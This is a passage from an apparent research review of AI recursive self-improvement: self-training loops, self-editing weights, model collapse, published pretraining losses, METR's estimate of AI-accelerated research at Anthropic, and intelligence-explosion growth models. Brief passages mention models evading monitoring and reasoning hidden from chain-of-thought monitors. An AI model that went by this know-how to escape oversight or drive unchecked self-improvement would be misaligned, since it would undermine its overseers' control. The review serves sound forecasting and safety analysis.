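Much of the gain also restored what Qwen3 could already do in its long-reasoning mode, which was switched off during training. With that mode on, the original 8-billion-weight model scored 62.1%, compared with 66.0% for the best trained version. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion weights, scored 36.9% with long reasoning on but only 26.9% after the new training. The gains probably sped up because the models were relearning to reason at length, and stopped once the models had relearned it.

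The trained model's score also depends on its longer answers. When Yin and colleagues cut off the 8-billion-weight model's answers at about 8,000 tokens, it scored 28.5%, slightly below the 29.2% of a model trained with the older frozen-teacher method. Prompting the model to continue its reasoning shortly before the limit raised its score to 35.1%.

### Alternating between workflows and training

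Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, describe a loop called MASS that alternates between two kinds of improvement. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, carries out research tasks, plans the work and judges the results. Each cycle goes as follows:

1. The model writes a workflow for a team of its own copies, including their roles, their order of work and what each should report.
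2. The team carries out the task. The model compares the result with its best so far and revises the workflow.
3. Using the best workflow for each task, the team makes 18 more attempts, and the model ranks them.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the top 15 attempts. They remove the workflow from the prompt, so the model learns to organise the work without being told how.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the results on three tasks outside the training set. After one cycle, the model beat the starting model in 53.9% of judgements. After a second cycle, it beat the one-cycle model in 60.8%. The later gain was larger, as compounding requires, but the evidence is weak because the 53.9% comes from only 30 pairs of results. If the judgements of each pair mostly agree, the standard error of that figure is about 9 points, which is more than the difference between the cycles.

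On four public research benchmarks, two cycles raised the score per output token by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6. The scores themselves rose less evenly:

| Test | Starting model | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceAgentBench (% solved) | 28.8 | 30.4 | 31.7 |
| MLR-Bench (research papers, out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| AstaBench (research projects, out of 1) | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
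| DSBench (data analysis, out of 1) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (% solved) | 37.5 | 35.3 | 35.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (% solved) | 62.6 | 61.8 | 61.1 |

The larger gain on MLR-Bench in the second cycle came with more finished papers. The starting model finished a paper in 31 of 60 attempts, the one-cycle model in 36 and the two-cycle model in 50. The average score of the finished papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 2.88, though the models finished different sets of tasks. Finishing more often is a real improvement, but this source of gains ends once the model finishes every paper. On DSBench, the score rose by only 2%, so most of the gain per token came from shorter output. Scores on the two coding benchmarks fell slightly.

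### A model that edits its own weights

Rounds could be very quick if a model could improve itself without a training run. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5-27B edit its weights by writing code. In each session, the model studied its graded answers to practice problems, tried changes to its weights and tested the edited version. It then either submitted an edit or withdrew. The researchers blocked gradients, the calculations that ordinary training uses to adjust weights.

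The model withdrew in five of eight sessions. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%. The edit changed one setting throughout the model and reduced the number of answers that ran out of tokens. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering.

Every session started from the original weights, and no edit built on an earlier one. Each submitted edit was better than the last, but the rising line on a graph of the results shows the best of several separate attempts rather than steady self-improvement. Fan and colleagues leave further rounds with the edited model to future work.

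The same experiment gives a reason to try those rounds. Models with 2, 4 and 9 billion weights either made no edit or broke themselves, so the ability to self-edit seems to improve with general ability. It is unknown whether a gain of 6.6 points makes a model noticeably better at editing itself.

### Comparing the improvers directly

A few experiments test the improver itself. Lee and colleagues had the starting model carry out workflows written either by itself or by the one-cycle MASS model. The MASS model's workflows won 64% of the comparisons. Because the same model carried out both sets, this result is better evidence than the rising scores are that training improved the model's ability to plan further work.

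*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports a larger effect from a system that rewrites its own improvement process. When the researchers applied both improvers to the same system with the same budget, the original added 4.9 points and the rewritten one added 7.2. Comparisons like this can reveal compounding, but this one covers only a single rewrite. One rewrite could make later rounds about 1.5 times as productive without making the next rewrite any better. A full comparison would also count the computing used to rewrite the improver.

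Other direct comparisons are less clear. *Hyperagents* (2026) started a search on olympiad mathematics grading with agents that had improved themselves in other fields. After 200 rounds, that search reached an accuracy of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for a search that began with the original agent. The confidence intervals largely overlap, at 0.55–0.72 and 0.51–0.68. Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an "ignition test" on AIDE², comparing old and new improvers, and the result was inconclusive.

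### Model collapse

A loop can also make a model worse. If each model trains only on the previous model's output, rare facts and unusual expressions gradually disappear, which researchers call model collapse. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, illustrates one cause with a simple calculation. Suppose a model chooses among a fixed set of outputs with probabilities qᵢ. A developer samples N outputs and makes their frequencies the next model's probabilities. Any output missing from the sample disappears for good. Diversity, measured as

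V = 1 − Σ qᵢ²

shrinks on average by a factor of 1 − 1/N per round. With 100 samples per round, only about 37% of the diversity remains after 100 rounds.

The expected loss stays small if the developer adds new data to the old instead of replacing it. Suppose the collection starts with 100 real examples and grows by 100 synthetic ones each round. Each batch then has less influence than the one before, and the same kind of calculation gives a total expected loss of less than 1%, however many rounds follow. Zenil notes that published studies also find that keeping or accumulating data can prevent the damage that replacement causes.

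In January 2026, Zenil argued that collapse was inevitable as the share of outside data approached zero. Processing data can't add information about the world that the data didn't contain, so a closed loop couldn't take a model beyond what its original training data supported. The September revision narrows this claim. If outside data makes up 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of the data in successive rounds, and so on, its share approaches zero, yet in Zenil's idealised model the original error still disappears. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original error remains permanently.

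The revised argument is that a model trained only to imitate its own output meets that goal best by not changing. To improve, it needs some independent standard, such as a test suite, a proof checker or an experiment. The training data can still be entirely synthetic, as when a chess program learns by playing against itself.

Most of the loops above have such a standard, so Zenil's argument doesn't rule them out. But a good checker can stop a loop from degrading without making it accelerate. Strozzi's loop had an exact checker, and its gains still shrank.

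Open-ended research is harder because the evaluator may need to improve along with the model. MASS made some progress on this. Its model's judgements agreed with those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 in 73% of cases at the start, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. But a company working with the strongest model would have no stronger judge to check that progress against.

### What would count as convincing evidence

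In a September survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) conclude that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing further ones, but they find no reliable evidence of accelerating self-improvement. A November survey, *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), also warns that a stronger agent isn't necessarily a better improver. The experiments described here fit both judgements. MASS and MetaRSI offer early signs of better improvers, but no loop has shown gains that keep growing over many rounds.

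A convincing experiment would compare at least three generations of improver on the same starting system. Suppose the first adds 4 points, the second 5 and the third 6.5, with equal budgets and on tasks that none of them had used before. That would be good evidence of compounding if the budgets included the resources used to produce each improver and the gains didn't come simply from longer answers. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a review of 114 studies, cites earlier calls for independent evaluation and full cost reporting for the same reasons.

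The experiment would also need many runs. If the gain from one improver typically varies by 2 points between runs, researchers would need about 32 runs of each of two improvers to detect a 1-point difference between them at two standard errors. With enough data, they could try to work out what *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would use a loop's early rounds to predict when it will level off.

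## Have recent gains at the leading companies come from pretraining or from what follows it?

Experiments with small models can test one method at a time, but they don't show how much each method contributes at the companies with the strongest models. Those companies seldom explain how they made a new model, but in November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published the pretraining loss of their past models. Outsiders can now see how much the base models improved between releases and infer how much of the progress came from later training and longer answers.

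### The change of pace in 2024

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace in four measures of progress. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The second is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes on half its attempts. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

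Because percentages stop at 100, Epoch AI's mathematics index instead uses an estimated ability θ for each model, with this formula for the chance of a correct answer:

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here b is the difficulty of the question and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and another raises it to 88%. Ability can keep rising as long as the tests include harder questions.

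Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted later releases. On three of the four measures, separate straight lines for ordinary and reasoning models did best. The reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones. Some smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the exact rate is uncertain.

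The jump coincided with three changes: companies used more RL, models began to write out their reasoning, and inference-time compute grew. Their effects can't be separated using the trend lines. WeirdML, the one measure without an acceleration, gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup that recent RL has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed. The other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to grade automatically, and progress elsewhere may have sped up less.

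*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's figures from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of computing.

### Large gains on an unchanged loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate the loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a text. A loss of 0.90 therefore means that the model gives the right token a probability of about 41% on geometric average, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

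Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses on November 22, 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many other methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates, and that developers should therefore track the loss. Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and with scores for some of OpenAI's models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, known as AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures:

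| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

These losses suggest that almost none of o1's lead over GPT-4o came from a better base model. Better text prediction can't explain a gain of 15.5 points when the losses are equal, though equal losses don't prove that two models share the same weights. o3's loss is slightly lower, so its base may have been GPT-4o's or a close relative.

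OpenAI pretrained a larger model, GPT-4.5, at about the same time. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. Between GPT-4o and o3, the score rose 22 points with hardly any change in the loss. That 22-point gain includes the benefit of longer answers, and GPT-4.5 also had some new post-training, so the figures don't allow an exact comparison of the two approaches.

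Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called Claude 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. This fits Amodei's remark that most of the improvement in that period came from post-training.

*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) draws the same conclusion for a longer period. OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress must have come from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. OpenAI may not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how it splits text into tokens, which could weaken this conclusion a little. A larger vocabulary packs more text into each token,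 which makes each token harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some improvement in pretraining. This doesn't affect comparisons between GPT-4o and later models that split text the same way.

### Pretraining speeds up in 2026

The flat period ended soon afterwards. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.90 to 0.76 takes about eleven months at the new rate and would have taken more than six years at the old one.

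According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. If the new rate of decline continued, OpenAI would cross that range about five to six months after reaching 0.76. But that rate is based on less than a year of data, and nobody has a tested method for predicting which abilities appear at which loss.

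The simplest explanation for the acceleration is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI president Greg Brockman then described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and used computing capacity that had grown in the meantime. gw calls this the explanation that others have to beat, without claiming that it is certainly right.

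The losses support part of this account. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, so the first part of the fall only returned OpenAI's newer models to a level the company had already reached. The later fall to 0.76 took them well below that level. A backlog of ideas and unused chips could still explain the later fall, but if so, losses should not keep falling this quickly.

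Mowshowitz says pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3, although The Next Web described GPT-5.5 as the first completely new base model since GPT-4.5. If both are right, OpenAI lowered the loss at least once without starting from scratch, perhaps by continuing to pretrain an existing model. A company that could only improve its current base could then get some of these gains too.

Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve comes from how the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. All of that data comes from OpenAI's own codebase, so training on a larger share of code could lower the loss without improving the model as much at other tasks. Raschka would also like to see the losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody can tell how much of the drop in loss came from better methods, which a software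 feedback loop could supply, and how much came from more chips, which it could not.

Broader measures of ability did not speed up sevenfold. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note on this mismatch. OpenAI's loss breaks from its trend, whereas ECI and another capability index, MCI, do not. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, a skill the loss doesn't measure. If models were rapidly getting better at using long answers in 2024 and 2025, their scores would have risen while the loss stood still. The indexes could then have stayed on trend in 2026 as pretraining accounted for more of the improvement.

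### Why Anthropic sped up

Anthropic's progress did accelerate on such an index. METR sent staff to the company from August to October 2026, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimates:

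| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

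METR's more important and less certain estimate is that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but METR thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favours a cause other than AI, but that cause is also redacted.

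The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes that the cause was instead Anthropic's adoption of large-scale RL, a year after OpenAI's. Kaplan's published scores fit this reasonably well. OpenAI gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 a year, while Anthropic gained 10 in the eight months from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or about 15 a year. Loss stayed nearly constant in both cases. Anthropic's rate rose to about 29 points a year after its break. Anthropic's later start would also explain why the acceleration looks smaller when METR includes other developers, since some of them had already sped up.

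METR's finding about compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to RL without making the total grow any faster. A stronger objection is that a switch to RL should give only a temporary boost. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong post, suggests that RL's share of training compute is already so high that it may be impossible to double again, yet Anthropic's index was still climbing quickly in the autumn. RL may therefore explain the break in late 2025 better than it explains the pace a year later. METR's own division of the causes is consistent with that.

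OpenAI's experience gives another reason to doubt the 80% estimate. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that if AI had nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should have seen a similar effect, because its models are not far behind. OpenAI's researchers were using about ten times as many tokens as in July and changing far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. That could mean the AI wasn't helping much, or that chips limited the number of experiments and the AI helped people choose better ones. The falling losses OpenAI published a few days later show that its pretraining had sped up, but not whether AI was responsible.

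### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Part of the dispute concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and which scored well above the company's earlier trend. In the model's system card, Anthropic estimated the change of pace in two ways. If the faster trend starts at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 index points a year, a factor of 1.9. If it starts at Opus 4.6, growth rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.3. The second estimate depends on two models released two months apart, so it mostly measures the jump between them.

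Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from AI, but kept the details secret. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspected larger or better pretraining instead, and guessed that training Mythos had taken about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. In December, according to Faisal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶. This means that outsiders had overestimated how much of Anthropic's progress came from larger training runs, though Greenblatt's guess could still be right because Mythos may be an exception.

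It matters whether progress jumped or sped up, because a jump may not happen again. dprkay redrew METR's graph to check which happened and found that the data fit a substantial jump at Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's data are evidence against a jump alone, but they don't imply that the pace was doubled for the whole year. dprkay thinks Anthropic progressed about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. The measurement errors are large enough that the bends in the line could be noise.

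Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, and its score fit the old trend. Later Opus models improved faster than the Mythos line, at nearly 35 points a year, which dprkay attributes partly to distillation from Mythos. If so, the advance behind Mythos, whatever its source, helped raise the Opus models' scores through post-training.

dprkay also noticed that two unreleased models on the graph share dates with public ones, and infers that each pair consists of two versions of the same pretrained model. The members of each pair differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, equal to about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. Further training of a fixed base was evidently still producing gains, though these two were small.

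### What a limit on pretraining would change

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits based on the loss and other measures, and stay below each limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the published figures and calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he argues that it makes a poor limit because it misses what RL adds, and so gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit on the loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher.

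Anthropic's loss curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models and has fallen over time, as OpenAI's has. The most capable system in use inside Anthropic has the lowest loss. Each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Kaplan adds that a company could stay under a limit by changing how it trains or tests a model so that the loss looks worse, without making the model any weaker.

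Kaplan also worries that companies that couldn't pretrain better models would put more effort into RL, perhaps on smaller base models. He thinks RL carries a greater risk of producing unintended behaviour. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions another objection from Anthropic, that companies could use the wait to find better ways to train. Kaplan would rather track the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

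His best examples come from 2024 and early 2025, when RL was growing quickly and OpenAI's loss was almost flat. A limit on the loss would have held back much more of OpenAI's progress in 2026. But in the earlier period, OpenAI got further on this index with base models that hardly improved than GPT-4.5 did through extra pretraining.

Pretraining also seems to improve a model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, while RL does not. A November 2026 OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Epoch AI had earlier observed that RL doesn't seem to be the cause. A company that kept its base model fixed would probably keep relying on long written answers, which would leave people more of the model's reasoning to read.

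## Could these improvements sustain a feedback loop on their own?

Better software lets AI systems do more research, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find. A software feedback loop speeds up only if the first effect is stronger. No experiment so far has shown gains that keep growing over many rounds, so the case for such a loop rests mostly on growth models and arguments about what might slow it down.

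### The growth model

The standard model depends on r, the returns to software research. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose r is 1.2. Doubling the software then takes 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times the cumulative research, so each doubling needs 1.78 times as much new research as the one before. But if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient does twice as much research. The next doubling therefore takes 1.78 / 2, or 0.89, times as long. In general,

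time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, and progress slows down. The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes one month:

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Months for 3 doublings | Months for 10 doublings | Months for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 3.6 | 25 | 164 |
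| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 10 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.7 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 |

Twenty doublings would take almost 14 years at 0.8 and about eight months at 1.2. Over three doublings, the two times would differ by less than a month.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) use a slightly more general version that multiplies the exponent by a number p, to allow for duplicated work and a fixed supply of computing for experiments. A p below 1 makes any speeding up or slowing down more gradual. They estimate that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating, at least at first, once AI has fully automated AI research. But they count every improvement except extra computing as software, including better pretraining methods. Nobody has estimated r for only post-training,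 scaffolds and the other routes that need no new pretraining.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) separates two kinds of progress that the simple model combines. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of computing, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks. Long-run growth therefore depends on whichever has the lower returns. Tadepalli estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22), and progress keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations.

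Longer reasoning lets an agent take on harder research but uses more computing per task. Distillation reduces the computing that research needs, but the student model seldom becomes much more capable than its teacher. Without new pretraining, a feedback loop would have to combine such methods so that both efficiency and capability keep rising. Even then, a shortage of computing for training or experiments could slow the loop. Tadepalli's model doesn't include this limit because it counts only the computing that runs AI researchers.

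A third estimate, from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. It holds that acceleration sustains itself if each extra index point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in their productivity from using Claude, which had improved by about 16 points since early 2025, when the gain was probably close to zero. That works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but that the benefit per point is rising. Their calculation includes all the gains from new base models, so a loop without new base models would probably be further from the threshold.

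### A ceiling on one base model

Davidson and Houlden assume that software can become between 1 million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient before it reaches its limit. They lower r a little with each doubling of efficiency, until it reaches zero at that limit. A single base model may leave much less room for improvement than they assume.

Suppose a base model allows only three more doublings, an eightfold improvement, and the first doubling takes a month. If r stays at 1.2, progress accelerates and the loop reaches the ceiling in 2.7 months, after which it cannot continue without a new base model. If r stays at 0.8, progress slows and reaching the ceiling takes 3.6 months. With a ceiling this low, it makes little difference whether progress accelerates.

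The height of the ceiling is unknown. Three doublings is slightly less than the jump to reasoning models, which Ho and Berg estimated was equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute. The limit that Lifland and colleagues suggested for competitive programming is about 13 doublings. With that much room, r would matter a great deal, because the loop would take about 7 months if r were 1.2 and 45 months if r were 0.8.

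A loop can also slow down because AI improves only part of the system. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. If two necessary processes each use half the computing, making one a hundred times more efficient makes the whole slightly less than twice as efficient. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Early acceleration in post-training or chip code would therefore be weak evidence that the whole loop could keep accelerating.

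The length of each round also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that ability can't rise towards infinity at a particular date unless the time per round shrinks towards zero. If a round always takes at least a week, growth can still be faster than exponential, but ability stays finite at every date. Skipping pretraining removes only one of the waits in each round.

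### Why a loop might not need new pretraining

The models in Tom Davidson's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (Forethought, 2025) leave out post-training and improvements in how efficiently a finished model runs. Davidson adds that these "could potentially allow very fast takeoff without needing to retrain from scratch". The two would reinforce each other, since greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers and post-training makes each of them better. But Davidson didn't model this possibility, and his remark doesn't include an estimate of how many doublings such improvements could provide.

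Anson Ho of Epoch AI suggests that better RL environments alone might be enough to sustain an explosion. Most models of the loop ignore the possibility that software progress depends on ever-larger training runs, but Ho thinks this dependence may be weaker for progress that comes from better data. As evidence, he notes that AI improved a good deal in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

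Later evidence on this is mixed. Better environments seem to have helped DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash a great deal, but RL in LegoEnv's environments added little. AI systems would also have to keep building harder environments, with graders that a stronger model can't fool. Ho doesn't know how far this could go, and he expects compute shortages to prevent a dramatic acceleration. He still puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement within a year of automating AI research at roughly 15%.

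Could a shortage of good data stop the loop? In September 2026, Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* considered two reasons to think so:

- **Data better than human work.** Developers now get much of their best data from experts and from software that people have written. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself, perhaps by thinking about each one for a long time.
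- **New techniques.** Today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, partly because people have written millions of pages and programs about it. A technique that AI has just invented has no such literature. Forethought calls the cost of making up for this a "paradigm tax".

Forethought answers that both problems slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress still accelerates. If one stage would have taken four months and the next stage one month, and everything takes 50% longer, they take six months and one and a half months. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

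The argument works if the handicap is constant. If each generation of tasks is harder to build and check than the last, r falls and the acceleration can stop. The argument also supports a software loop in general better than a loop that keeps the same base model. Forethought expects AI to invent techniques as important as the Transformer, and a company would usually have to pretrain a new model to use a new design. An old base model would also have to learn about every new technique from later training or long prompts. Continued pretraining on synthetic text, as in EntiGraph, could help it learn them.

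### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI research without causing explosive progress. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects), he argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop, larger gains in each round, and losses from friction that don't grow. He expects friction to undermine all three, leaving progress closer to linear than exponential.

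His first reason is that agents are good at improving one number, while a general model has to do well on many things at once. Lambert says that over 90% of the challenge of good post-training is getting the last 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He allows that post-training suits automation better than pretraining in one respect. An RL environment can usually also serve as a test, whereas a lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model.

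Lambert also doubts that a company could make good use of thousands of agents. A researcher can find work for three or four of them, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 useful tasks a day. He illustrates this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / N)

Here f is the share of the work that workers can do in parallel, and N is the number of workers. If f is 90%, then 30 agents make the work 7.7 times as fast, 300 agents make it 9.7 times as fast, and no number of agents can make it more than 10 times as fast. Copies of one model also tend to have similar ideas, so many of them would repeat each other's work. People will also still decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

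People who think the loop could sustain itself can reply that their mathematical models already include some of this. The number p allows for duplicated work, and estimates of r reflect how much harder improvements have become to find. A better agent might also speed up the part of the work that can't run in parallel, such as choosing the next experiment. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

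However, past data may not show how bad the problem of parallel work could become. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that how well research can be divided up may matter much more when research effort grows extremely quickly. No AI company has increased its research staff a thousandfold in a few months. Lambert's objection therefore seems strongest against loops that mainly add more copies of the same agent, as improvements in running efficiency would.

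### Gains that appear only at scale

The main empirical evidence against a loop on fixed chips comes from pretraining. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small models, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computing the models then needed. They also trained old and new designs at several sizes to see whether the new designs' advantage grew with size.

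Gundlach and colleagues found that most improvements gave small gains that were about the same at every size they tested. The two big exceptions were replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, and better balancing model size against the amount of training text. Both become more valuable as training runs grow. For runs of the size common in 2023, the researchers estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times by that year, or 11.7 doublings. These two changes account for 10.3 of those doublings. In a run about a million times smaller, the total gain might be only 20 times, or a little over four doublings.

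If future discoveries follow this pattern, a company with a fixed stock of chips would miss most of their benefit. It might not recognise the best ones, since they can look unimpressive in small experiments. Forethought accepts that this could block an explosion. If progress would have been half as fast without growth in training compute, r would also be halved, so a median of 1.2 would become 0.6. Each doubling would then take about 1.6 times as long as the one before.

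Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* offers a rough check from September 2026. The researchers combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025 and trained each combination with the same small amounts of computing. At the largest amount, newer data improved efficiency 12-fold and newer designs 3.7-fold. Using both multiplied efficiency by about 1.57 a year, compared with the usual estimate of three. Measured in doublings, this is about 40% of the usual rate, close to Forethought's hypothetical half. The two figures rely on different tests, and the experiment left out synthetic data and new sources of text, so the match may be partly luck.

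One of two good replies to Gundlach and colleagues is that researchers had strong reason to look for methods that paid off in larger runs, because the computing used for leading models was growing about fourfold a year. AI systems doing research with a fixed supply of chips would look for methods that don't need larger runs. Ho doubts that they would find much, because people would probably have found large gains of that kind already, but he grants that far better researchers might succeed where people haven't.

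The other reply is that the study covers the wrong kind of progress, because it stops in 2023 and leaves out RL, reasoning and scaffolds, the improvements a loop without new pretraining would use. Its largest models also had under 30 million weights, and the headline figures come from extrapolating their trends to training runs more than 10,000 times larger.

But post-training may depend on scale too. Ho notes that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on GPT-2. In the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, RL became more useful once a model was well pretrained, and Khatri and colleagues found a much higher ceiling for a larger base model. If post-training does depend on scale, the company could keep improving its current model on fixed chips, but the total improvement would be limited by how much pretraining that model had already received.

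### When agents help with the next pretraining run

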